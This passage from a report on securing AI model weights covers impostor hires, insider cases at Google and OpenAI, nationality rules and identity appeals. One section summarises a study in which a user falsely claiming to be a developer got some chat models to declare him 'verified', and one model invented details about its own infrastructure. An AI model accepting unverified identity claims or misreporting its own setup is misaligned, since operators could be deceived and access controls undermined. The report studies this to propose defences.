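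The US government has made the same mistake. Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026) reported that the FBI found a North Korean remote worker at an unnamed federal agency in July. Experts thought the worker had probably come through a contractor, because applicants for federal jobs undergo extensive identity proofing and background investigations. A former official said people in support roles often don't undergo these checks.

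AI developers face the same risk if they let staffing firms vouch for repair technicians or temporary engineers. One of the Americans who pleaded guilty in 2025 ran a company that supplied "certified" IT workers he knew were using false and stolen identities. A developer should check contractors itself before giving them privileged access.

### When the papers are false

An indictment that the Justice Department unsealed in June 2025 describes an impostor whose job resembled that of an engineer with permission to change a training run. He used a stolen identity to get hired by a blockchain company in Atlanta in about December 2020. In March 2022, prosecutors allege, he changed the source code of two smart contracts (programs that move digital money automatically) and took about $740,000. A month earlier, a teammate who had used an alias to get hired by a Serbian company allegedly took about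 $175,000 from it. The defendants remain at large, and no court has tested the allegations.

If the indictment is right, the man in Atlanta worked for about 15 months before he stole anything, so a few months' probation would not have exposed him. The Serbian company also hired a third member of the team on his colleague's recommendation. An AI developer that relied on such a recommendation could end up with two impostors from the same team as its approvers for dual authorisation. A developer should not treat one custodian's word as evidence of another's identity.

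The cybersecurity firm KnowBe4 discovered its false hire sooner. According to ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up*, the new employee tried to load malware onto a company device, and the firm quickly stopped the attempt. Its security limited the damage after its hiring process had failed. An impostor who quietly did the job would have been much harder to notice, and the security company Huntress says many of these workers do that.

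Comparing different applicants' documents can expose forgeries that look convincing on their own. Help Net Security's *North Korean remote workers are broadening their job hunt beyond IT* (2026) described how Huntress did this with two suspected North Korean workers in Australian healthcare. The dates on their documents matched suspiciously, their electricity bills contained the same misprints, and the photos of both sets of documents were taken minutes apart with the same model of phone.

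A developer with ten weight custodians has few files to compare, while a verification firm such as Persona has many. This is an advantage of using one large firm, but comparing files requires keeping them, which conflicts with the privacy argument for deleting documents soon after each check. A firm could preserve some of the benefit by keeping document numbers and issue dates and deleting the images, but it could then no longer notice that two applicants had used the same photograph.

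Checking the digital signature on a passport's chip is a better defence against forged images, because a forger cannot produce a new signature from the issuing state. The checker still needs the face comparison to catch someone using a stolen passport.

No check of this kind is perfect, and persistent applicants get many chances to pass. ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’* reported that North Korean workers used at least 22 invented personas and sent up to 60 job applications a day. The security company Recorded Future, which studied the workers, found that they had got into at least ten organisations.

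Suppose, for illustration, that an identity check stops 98% of impostors and each attempt is independent. If a group sends 50 impostors to the check, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This is why the same check can be adequate for custodians and inadequate for customers. A developer can limit attempts to become a custodian by filling those few posts with staff who have worked in its offices for years, but anyone in the world may apply for a customer account.

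A stricter check would stop more impostors but usually turn away more honest people as well. If a developer checks 10,000 applicants, of whom ten are impostors, a check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others produces about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the people it flags would be impostors. These figures are invented too, but most of the people flagged will be honest whenever impostors are rare, so a developer needs someone to review failed checks before rejecting anybody.

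### When a real person lends a name

Even a perfect document check would accept a person who presents her own passport but plans to let somebody else do the job. Three Americans who pleaded guilty in Georgia had knowingly provided their identities to overseas IT workers between 2019 and 2022. They hosted the workers' laptops and helped them through employers' vetting, and two took drug tests in the workers' place.

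The three were paid little for this help. One, a serving US soldier, received at least $51,397, and the others received at least $4,500 and $3,450. The workers' salaries came to about $1.28 million. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a frontier model could pay someone with a clean record far more to lend their identity. An AI developer that vetted the lender would learn about that person's debts and travel, but nothing about the person using the keyboard.

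Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, issued a joint warning on 31 July 2026. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) urges strict document review and in-person interviews, but warns that intermediaries now attend job interviews and even meet employers face to face. An FBI official in Dallas told reporters in October that people had taken money to appear at interviews and complete fingerprinting.

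Meeting applicants in person is still worthwhile. Remote applicants can try again from abroad at little risk, whereas an intermediary who comes to the office must be in the country and show his face to people who may later identify him. Prosecutors have had much more success against Americans who helped these schemes than against workers overseas. In 2026 the Justice Department announced 18-month prison sentences for two laptop-farm hosts, the seventh and eighth sentenced in five months.

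A single meeting links a passport to the person in the room but not to the person who later does the work, so the developer has to keep checking that they are the same person. NIST's level 3 requires a biometric sample, and with a custodian's consent, the developer could check her against it whenever she enters the room that holds the weights.

Suppose an intermediary enrols under his own name as the engineer who will maintain the storage system. If all the work happens inside a guarded room, he has to come in every day and do it himself. He could still steal for whoever sent him, but he couldn't have someone else do the job in his place. This protection is much weaker if he can log in from home. A Maryland man received 15 months in prison for letting a North Korean in China do software work for the Federal Aviation Administration, and the Justice Department said that accomplices reached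 sensitive government systems from China.

Engineers who change training code often need no access to the room with the weights, so a developer may let them work anywhere. If it does, it should at minimum enrol them in person, repeat the biometric comparison at unpredictable times and confirm where their computers are. Recorded Future likewise advises companies to check identity and the location of equipment after hiring. For the changes that could do the most damage, the developer could require engineers to work in the office.

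### One person behind several names

Recorded Future also saw one operative manage at least four identities at once. Such an operative would defeat dual authorisation if two of the identities belonged to approvers. A developer can guard against this by comparing every custodian's stored biometric sample with every other's. With ten custodians there are only 45 pairs, so a person could review the results.

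Comparing everyone with everyone is harder for a developer with millions of customers, but duplicate accounts often leave other traces. The July alert lists several that platforms should watch for, including:

- several accounts that rely on the same identity document
- an account holder whose name differs from the name on the payment account
- one account in use from several network addresses within a short time

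Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A researcher on a business trip also logs in from several addresses, and a student may pay with a parent's card. A developer should treat the signs as reasons to check again, not as proof of fraud.

OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person would not stop twenty people from each verifying an account honestly and then renting it to the same customer. Someone who wanted to train an imitation of a model could spread their queries across those accounts so that no single account looked unusual.

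The developer would then have to look for related questions across accounts, whatever names the customers had given. Identity checks would still give investigators people to question, and they would make the operation more expensive because every new account would need another willing person.

### When a model believes the claim

An impostor doesn't need forged documents if a system accepts a claim of identity without checking it. This matters more as companies let AI agents run code, move files and operate other software, because an agent may receive instructions from someone who only claims to be in charge.

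In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) examined how five chat models respond to a user who falsely claims to have helped build them. They first asked the models whether the conversation alone could verify the claim, then asked for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. They answered the questions in detail, using public information and general engineering knowledge, and asked for a verdict of "verified", "not verified" or "cannot verify". They never provided an employee record, a company login or any other outside evidence.

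All five models rejected the unsupported identity claim, but only Claude and ChatGPT continued to reject it. Claude refused to create a test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity, and returned "cannot verify".

Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 both returned "verified". Each wrote its own questions about supposedly private matters, such as undisclosed training data, and, having no answer key, judged the answers by its own criteria. Llama 3.2 also accepted the false identity after a longer conversation. It then claimed to see details of its own settings and infrastructure, some of which conflicted with the Windows computer it was running on.

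Acceptance did not appear to give the user any new powers. When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether the verdict changed the user's access, both models answered that it did not. These answers are weak evidence, because a model's predictions of its own behavior can be wrong. Llama's behavior is more direct evidence, because it still refused requests for server names, internal network addresses and secret keys after accepting the user as its developer.

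The experiment shows that this failure can occur, but not how often it does. Abbas and Xu report no repeated runs and do not give version numbers for ChatGPT or Claude. Llama also went through a different sequence of questions, so its result is not strictly comparable with the others.

The verdict could do harm if other software relied on it. For example, an agent might save a note that a user is a verified developer, and another program might later read the note and unlock a tool. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but they propose a rule that would prevent it, under which no text from the user or the model may create or change a verified identity. A record of a person's role should include who issued it, how strong the evidence was and when it expires, and the model should not be able to edit those details.

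Suppose an AI agent helps to run the computers that store a model's weights, and someone messages it claiming to be the head of infrastructure and to need a copy urgently. The storage system should check the sender's login, the permissions attached to it and the second custodian's approval, and refuse the transfer if any of them is missing. It should ignore whatever the agent has concluded about the sender.

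Harder questions would not make the agent's own test safe. A former custodian could answer every question about the storage system correctly and still have no right to enter it. Human interviewers can also put too much trust in a correct answer. The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026) described a video in which an interviewer asked a suspected North Korean applicant to insult Kim Jong-un, and the applicant ended the call. That was a good reason to suspect him, but an applicant who repeated the insult would have proved nothing about who he was.

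Evidence of identity therefore has to come from outside the conversation, whether the listener is a person or a model. The check can rest on a document signed by its issuer, a biometric sample from an earlier meeting, or a key the developer gave the person it enrolled.

### What in-person enrolment and hardware keys can fix

The developer can combine these forms of evidence in one visit when it verifies a weight custodian. It reads the chip in her passport, compares her face with the photograph, takes a biometric sample and gives her a hardware key.

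| Failure | What in-person enrolment does | What a hardware key does | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Makes forged or stolen papers much harder to use | Nothing, because an impostor can hold a key | A close lookalike, or a genuine document that a state issued in a false name |
| Lent identity | Confirms who the lender is | Little, because the lender can hand over the key and PIN | Someone else doing the work, unless the developer repeats the biometric check |
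| Stolen credential | Provides a sample for checking her again before replacing a lost key | Defeats stolen passwords and fake login pages | Theft of the key together with its PIN, or of an active login |
| Unchecked claim | Nothing, if the system never asks for proof | Stops the impostor if the system demands the key | Staff or software that can act without a login |

A state that wants to plant an agent can issue a real passport in an invented name, with a valid digital signature on the chip. In-person enrolment would then correctly match the agent to the passport, even though the person it names doesn't exist. Only vetting has a chance of detecting this, by looking for the schools, employers and neighbours a real person would have had.

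A hardware key, however carefully enrolled, also doesn't by itself stop someone from using a stolen login token. Many systems issue a temporary digital token after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every action, and a thief who copies the token can use the account until it expires. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens in 2025 exploited credentials that belonged to software, so an employee's hardware key would not have stopped them from using those tokens. A developer can make tokens expire quickly, tie them to a particular machine and require a fresh tap of the key before anyone copies weights or changes a training run.

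In-person enrolment is practical for a few dozen custodians but not for every customer. Remote identity proofing and a hardware key are a reasonable compromise for most accounts, because the developer can close them. None of these measures protects against a custodian who enrols under her own name, keeps the key to herself and decides to steal the model.

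## What a verified identity and a nationality say about later conduct

Google knew Linwei Ding's identity and had employed him for about three years when he began copying its confidential files. OpenAI also knew the identity of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026 over a hidden recording device. Neither man is accused of taking model weights, and the courts have established less about both than the first headlines suggested.

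### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, he uploaded files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They would be useful for training large models, but they were not a model.

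Over the same period, prosecutors said, he attended investor meetings for one Chinese technology company and founded another in 2023 without telling Google about either, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. They also said an intern used his Google badge several times while he was in China promoting his company, so that he would seem to be at the office. If so, the entry records were wrong about where he was, even though the badge was genuine and belonged to a real employee.

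In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quoted an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the trial judge threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August.

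The judge found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, after the uploads had stopped.

The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google*). The sanctions do not restore the espionage verdict. A Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried that month still reported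 that the jury had convicted him of giving the material to China, which goes further than the convictions that stand.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October OpenAI fired Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked there since July 2025, and federal agents arrested him.

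Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that cameras recorded him near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Prosecutors also accuse him of asking an AI chatbot for help programming the recorder. OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

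Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character". He stressed that the charge concerned a recording law and did not accuse his client of stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent. In The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), he also objected that Alfozan's birthplace had drawn the most attention, saying that "where someone was born is not evidence of anything".

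Arguing against bail, prosecutors said that Alfozan's phone showed frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets there for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he was about to start parental leave and that immigration rules required his wife to leave. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay his whole bond, which the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, compared to "a complete blank check". Tse kept him in jail on 19 October, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

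Five weeks later the same judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. By then prosecutors had told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Tse said the case so far contained "no spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At that hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for his work, so its presence doesn't prove theft. Alfozan's current lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory".

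On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to put Alfozan back in custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as 3 December. His trial was due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to ask for more time. He denies the single charge of secret recording, and no court has yet decided it.

### How much one employee could see

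The harm a disloyal employee can do depends on what the company lets ordinary staff read. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described wide access. The company stored most of its code in one shared collection, so anyone with access could see many projects unrelated to their own work. In the past it also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some staff had complained to senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and several came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

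OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate collections with strict access controls, and that the shared collection contains only part of its code and not the model weights. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

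The two accounts are compatible. If OpenAI is right, an employee reading the shared code could not take a model but could still learn a good deal about how the company builds one. The collection's size and disorder once gave it some protection, because a thief had to know where to look, but AI agents can now search it. A court filing alleges that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers.

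Wide access also lets someone with a stolen login do almost as much as an insider. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared code. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk.

A company has to vet everyone who can reach the important files. It can study 20 people closely, but for 2,000 it needs a way to screen large groups, and no such method works well.

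### Why most of the people a screen flags are loyal

Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are disloyal. It screens everyone with questionnaires, record checks and interviews. The screening catches 80% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones. These numbers are invented and assume the screening is more accurate than it would be in practice.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
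|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyal | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Loyal | 99.9 | 1,898.1 | 1,998 |
| All staff | 101.5 | 1,898.5 | 2,000 |

On average the screen flags about 101 people, of whom fewer than two are disloyal. The chance that a flagged person is disloyal is

(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.6%

or about one in 63. The screen has not failed, since the chance before it was one in 1,000. But a company that dismissed everyone it flagged would lose about a hundred loyal people, and there would still be a 36% chance that at least one of the two disloyal employees had kept the job. The US National Research Council published the classic calculation of this kind in 2003, about screening for spies. The problem is the same one that makes most failed identity checks false alarms, but it is harder to fix here. An honest applicant who fails a document check can bring a better document, while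 an honest engineer has no document that proves she will stay loyal.

A stricter definition of what counts as suspicious would help only if it wrongly flagged very few loyal employees. For half of the flagged people to be disloyal, the screen would have to catch 80% of disloyal employees while wrongly flagging only about one loyal employee in 1,250.

A second round of checks on the 101 would leave about six people, one or two of them disloyal, if it were as accurate as the first and independent of it. The two rounds are unlikely to be independent, because a trained agent will tell every interviewer the same prepared story, and a loyal engineer with relatives in Shanghai will raise the same concern both times.

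Repeated screening also adds false alarms. Under the SL5 draft's 13-month cycle, a custodian is rescreened nine times in ten years. If each rescreening had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging her, 37% of loyal custodians would be flagged at least once. A flag should therefore start an inquiry, perhaps with the custodian's access narrowed until it ends, but should not decide anything by itself.

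The burden is much smaller when the screen covers only weight custodians. With 20 of them, it wrongly flags one person on average, and the company can investigate that case properly. A flag may also be stronger evidence of disloyalty, because a foreign intelligence service has more reason to target custodians than catering staff. If one custodian in 100 were disloyal, a flagged custodian would have about a one in seven chance of being disloyal. By contrast, a developer that screened millions of account holders for loyalty would flag more people than it could investigate.

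The accuracy of real clearance vetting is hard to establish. Investigators don't know about the betrayals they missed, and they seldom learn how rejected applicants would have behaved. The few known traitors had usually passed their vetting, but this is weak evidence against vetting because people who failed it never got the chance to betray anyone. Any figure for the share of insiders that a vetting scheme stops is therefore suspect, including the 80% used here.

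Screening also becomes less reliable over time. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider threats, told the Wall Street Journal that verifying an identity and then trusting the person can miss threats that develop later. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Ding's case supports him. Ding's first known upload came about three years after Google hired him in 2019, and there may have been nothing to find when he was hired. OpenAI's own security training assumes that people can change or make mistakes after they join. In one of its scenarios, a spy takes a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there as a parent, and asks about work. Even a loyal employee could do damage by answering too freely.

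### When showing someone a file counts as an export

Nationality is quicker to check than contacts or debts because it is shown on a passport. US law already restricts access to some technology by nationality through the deemed-export rule. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a French engineer, the law treats this as an export to France, even if the engineer never leaves California, and the company may need a licence before sharing the code.

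The rule applies to foreign persons, which broadly means people who are not US citizens, permanent residents or protected persons such as refugees. A company must apply for a licence separately for each employee and include a CV, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. Exceptions let nationals of some partner countries see certain technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception.

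Defence contractors and chip makers have been subject to this rule for decades, and it works fairly well for them because they know what is in their files. But a model can produce something new each time somebody asks it a question, and according to Just Security, an answer may count as controlled technology even when the model itself does not. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help with a chemical weapon may receive controlled information if it can, and the company can't know this in advance. Just Security recommends that AI companies log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, rather than who opens which stored file, as other industries do.

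### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government went further and controlled access to two models themselves, regardless of their answers. Officials had already suggested barring foreign employees at US AI companies from frontier models, according to press reports cited by Just Security, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence to export or transfer Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any destination, or to release either model to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. The letter did not restrict use by Americans in the United States, but Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for all users worldwide. It also blocked access for its own foreign employees.

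The department lifted the controls on 30 June after about two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began to restore access. The settlement covered only those two models, and the government could send a similar letter about another model or to another company.

Better identity checks would have given Anthropic only limited help. Many people prove their identity with a driving licence, which usually doesn't show citizenship. A foreign passport shows citizenship, but not whether the holder is a US permanent resident or a refugee, either of which would put them outside the definition of a foreign person. To obey the letter without a general suspension, Anthropic would have had to collect immigration papers from many customers who only wanted to ask the model questions. It could apply the order to its staff much more easily, because US employers have to check that the people they hire are allowed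 to work in the country.

The order also did not distinguish between having an account and holding the weights. A customer in Paris lost access along with everyone else, even though Anthropic could have disconnected that customer immediately at any time. If the government feared that foreigners would steal the models, closing ordinary accounts did little to prevent that. The order makes more sense if officials feared what foreigners could do with the models' answers, but then the obvious remedy was to restrict the dangerous capabilities.

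### The case for limits by nationality

The best argument for such limits is that governments can put pressure on their citizens, and accepting it does not require believing that foreigners are less honest. An engineer may not want to betray her employer, but she may find it very hard to refuse a government that controls her parents' pensions, her brother's job and her own passport. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law gives this pressure a legal basis by obliging citizens to assist state intelligence work. Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a national security vulnerability, and have alleged that some of them share secrets with Beijing.

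A second government can also weaken the threat of punishment, because a thief who can move to a country that will protect him has less to fear from an American court. Prosecutors argued that Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to leave the United States before trial, and the consulate's offer to cover his bond would have made leaving cheaper. He may be innocent and intend to stay.

Nationality is also hard to hide from an employer that checks passports properly. A private company can't search intelligence files, and an agent can leave a foreign contact off a questionnaire. If the company needs only ten weight custodians and the harm from one mistake could be permanent, it may reasonably prefer a crude rule based on nationality because it can't enforce a fair one.

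The nationality rule is very crude, though. Suppose 400 of the company's 2,000 employees come from a rival country, and each is five times as likely to be disloyal as a colleague from elsewhere. If the company still has two disloyal employees in all, about 1.1 of them will be among the 400 on average. Excluding the whole group would therefore also exclude about 399 loyal people. The rule would catch 56% of disloyal employees and wrongly flag 20% of loyal ones. The imaginary vetting scheme does better on both counts, even though the assumed fivefold difference favours the nationality rule.

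The two insider cases are weak evidence that nationality predicts later conduct. Both men come from abroad, but so do many of their colleagues. Just Security cites an estimate that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. If the same were true of these companies' engineers, two picked at random would both fit that description 49% of the time. Investigators may also look harder at people with foreign ties, which would bring more such cases to court.

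A ban on foreign persons would not have stopped Ding or Alfozan, because the export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, before the first known upload in May 2022, and Alfozan became one in 2020, before joining OpenAI in 2025. A stricter rule based on citizenship or birthplace would have stopped both. But Alfozan's lawyers say he was about to become an American citizen, and after that only a birthplace rule would have excluded him. Such a rule would also exclude Americans who left the country in question as infants.

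An adversary would adapt to a nationality rule by using people who satisfy it. According to Just Security, Beijing's talent programmes have also pursued leading researchers with no ties to China. The serving US soldier who rented his identity to North Korean workers would have satisfied any nationality rule.

### Judging contacts and conduct

In other industries, companies that handle controlled technology manage foreign employees with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may see controlled material and on what conditions. Under the Commerce Department's guidance, a plan should include management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security proposes that every frontier developer with foreign staff who might see controlled information have one.

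For an engineer from Shanghai who wants to join a training team, the plan might work like this:

1. The company works out which files, and which kinds of model output, the export rules control.
2. It checks her immigration status and compares her name with government lists.
3. Because she will use unreleased models, it asks about her substantive contacts. US arms-export rules use this term for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there.
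4. If her job includes controlled material and she needs a licence, the company applies for one and keeps her off that part of the work while she waits.
5. The company logs her use of internal models and reviews her access when her duties change.

If she later became a weight custodian, she would need the fuller investigation that supporters of clearance-style vetting want, and dual authorisation for any irreversible action.

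A scheme of this kind assesses whether someone could be pressured, which is what people fear. A Chinese engineer whose whole family has moved to California may be harder to pressure than a Texan who owes money to a business partner in Shenzhen, but a nationality rule would treat the engineer as the greater risk.

It also means the United States loses fewer researchers. According to a survey that Just Security cites, 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. Beijing is trying to recruit them back, so they could leave if American companies become unpleasant to work for.

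Such a plan probably would not have caught Ding. He allegedly kept his Chinese ventures secret from Google, and he could have lied about them on a questionnaire too. He began uploading files in May 2022, and prosecutors date his talks with the first Chinese company to around June, so a review of his contacts that spring might have found nothing. Google could in principle have detected him by his conduct, since he moved hundreds of confidential files to a personal account over nearly a year. A company can monitor such transfers without knowing where anyone was born.

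Alfozan's contacts would have been easier to find. His lawyers say he travelled between the United States and Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years, which almost any definition would count as regular travel. An engineer with family in Riyadh might travel as often for weddings and holidays, but the trips would have been a reason to ask him questions. A frank answer about a royal who wanted to hire him could have led OpenAI to limit what he saw, and an evasive answer would have been more informative than the travel.

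Just Security cites decades of experience with these plans but gives no figures on thefts prevented. The plans were originally meant to help companies comply with export law, and a company can comply fully while an American citizen copies the weights. A developer that adopts a plan should therefore apply the logging and access limits to everyone, which would also make these measures less insulting to foreign staff.

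Nationality would still matter under such a plan, because the company can't waive the law. Arms-export policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, and a developer may not know beforehand whether the arms-export rules will cover a model's answer. Just Security proposes keeping these employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as some chemical and biological tests, and letting them use the models for everything else. The engineer from Shanghai would miss some projects because of her nationality, however clean her record, but she could still help train the model.

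## How people without standard credentials could gain access

Many honest applicants lack a valid passport, an employer or a past that investigators can check. A refugee's passport may have expired with no embassy willing to renew it. An independent security researcher has no employer to vouch for her, and a 22-year-old has little past to investigate. These gaps don't make them dangerous, but an impostor could give the same explanations, so a developer can't simply take their word.

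The developer can accept different evidence from people without standard credentials, provided it is just as convincing, or offer them access that would do less harm if the developer turned out to be wrong about them. In either case, it must not lower the assurance it requires for custody of the weights.

This rule is needed because applicants choose their own route. Suppose the normal check stops 98% of impostors and the fallback stops only 80%. A group that sends ten impostors has an 18% chance of getting at least one through the normal check, but an 89% chance through the fallback. The group will pick the fallback, so the normal check will protect very little. NIST has a similar rule for identity proofing, which requires the different routes an organisation offers to give "comparable assurance in aggregate".

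### What exactly is missing

Some people have no identity document that the developer accepts. They include refugees, people from countries the developer doesn't serve, and people whose only valid ID is on their phone. They need the developer to accept other documents, or the same documents in another form.

Other people have documents that no longer match them. They may have married, changed gender, had facial surgery or moved to a country that spells their name differently. They often have plenty of evidence of their identity and mainly need a person to review it.

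Independent researchers can have valid identity documents but no institutional affiliation. Another identity check won't help them, because the model's developer already knows who they are. The developer wants someone to take responsibility for them, or a reason to think that isn't necessary.

Recent migrants and young adults may lack a history to investigate. This mostly affects vetting, but it can interfere with proofing too. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* recommends checking how long an applicant has had the same phone or email account, because fraudsters often use new ones. Someone who arrived in the country last month also has a new phone number, and probably a new address and bank account.

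### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

The developers' public rules cover accounts but don't address custody of model weights. This table compares OpenAI's October 2026 and Anthropic's June 2026 lists of identity documents with the grades NIST gives the same documents.

| Document | OpenAI | Anthropic | NIST's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport with a chip | Accepts | Accepts | Superior, or strong if nobody reads the chip |
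| Physical driving licence | Accepts | Accepts | Strong |
| Employment authorisation card | Accepts | No mention | No mention |
| US refugee travel document | No mention | No mention | Strong |
| Mobile driving licence | Rejects | Rejects | Superior |
| Temporary paper licence | Rejects | Rejects | No mention |
| Student or company card | Rejects | Rejects | Fair |

Anthropic gives only common examples of what it accepts, so it may take some of the documents it doesn't mention.

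Both companies reject digital IDs, although NIST puts mobile driving licences and the European Union's digital identity wallet in its highest grade. This is probably because the companies' check relies on photographs of a physical card, and a photograph of a phone screen doesn't contain the digital signature that makes the ID trustworthy. If so, the companies could accept digital IDs by reading the signature, without lowering their standard.

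OpenAI's list of accepted IDs accommodates migrants fairly well because it includes residence permits and employment authorisation cards. Someone from an unsupported country who lives in Germany could probably use a German permit. But OpenAI rejects expired IDs, and Anthropic lists an expired ID as one reason a check may fail. Anthropic also says it may ban an account created from an unsupported location, so people who live in one could lose access even with a valid ID.

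### Exceptions and appeals

In June 2026 OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* said the company was "unable to provide any exceptions". That wording may be out of date. By October OpenAI's instructions for organisations said that some verification processes allow retries or appeals, and that applicants would be told in their notice if theirs did. The company still said that nobody can manually override a result and that it would not give further details about a decision. People who fail keep any access they already had.

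OpenAI's cyber programme has been stricter, at least for one applicant. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complained that their application had failed even though the identity check had succeeded. A support worker replied that the programme allowed neither retries nor appeals. After the researcher posted again, support promised to keep reviewing the case through a ticket. The researcher also said that a colleague had gained access after several tries on different devices, which would suggest a technical fault.

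This is one person's account, and outsiders can't check it. The reply also no longer describes the whole programme, which now comes under Daybreak. OpenAI has since told people to reapply if it suspended their Blue accounts because of a verification fault, so it allows second attempts in at least some cases.

Anthropic was more forgiving in June. It let people try several times to verify their identity, and if they still failed, they could use a form to ask staff to look at the problem. Banned users could appeal through a separate process.

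Appeals are important because even a good automated check can reject many honest people. NIST allows software that inspects photographed documents to reject up to 10% of genuine ones, and software that compares faces to reject up to 1% of genuine matches. If the two errors are independent, a system at both limits would reject about 11% of honest applicants (1 − 0.9 × 0.99). These are the highest error rates NIST permits, not measurements of Persona's software, and a clearer photograph would solve many of the cases. Some groups may also be rejected more often than others, because NIST lets the error rate for a group defined by age, sex or skin tone be up to 25% higher than the overall rate.

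OpenAI has a good reason for saying little about why someone failed verification. A fraudster with a stolen but incomplete file could submit different birth dates until the system accepted one. NIST requires checkers to prevent unsuccessful applicants from using such attempts to learn which of their claims were correct. This justifies withholding some details from the applicant, but a trained employee could still review the file and correct a mistake.

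NIST also requires a way to resolve complaints that is easy to find and use, and expects the checker to measure whether it works. Private developers don't have to follow these rules, but adopting them would be sensible. An applicant could learn the general reason for a refusal, such as an unreadable document or a name that doesn't match, and what kinds of evidence would help. A different reviewer should then decide.

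### Trusted referees

A trusted referee is the obvious person to decide whether to accept applicants without standard credentials. NIST distinguishes referees from ordinary proofing agents, who can judge whether a card looks altered but get less training for unusual cases. A referee can work for the organisation checking identities, an outside service or the organisation that will rely on the result.

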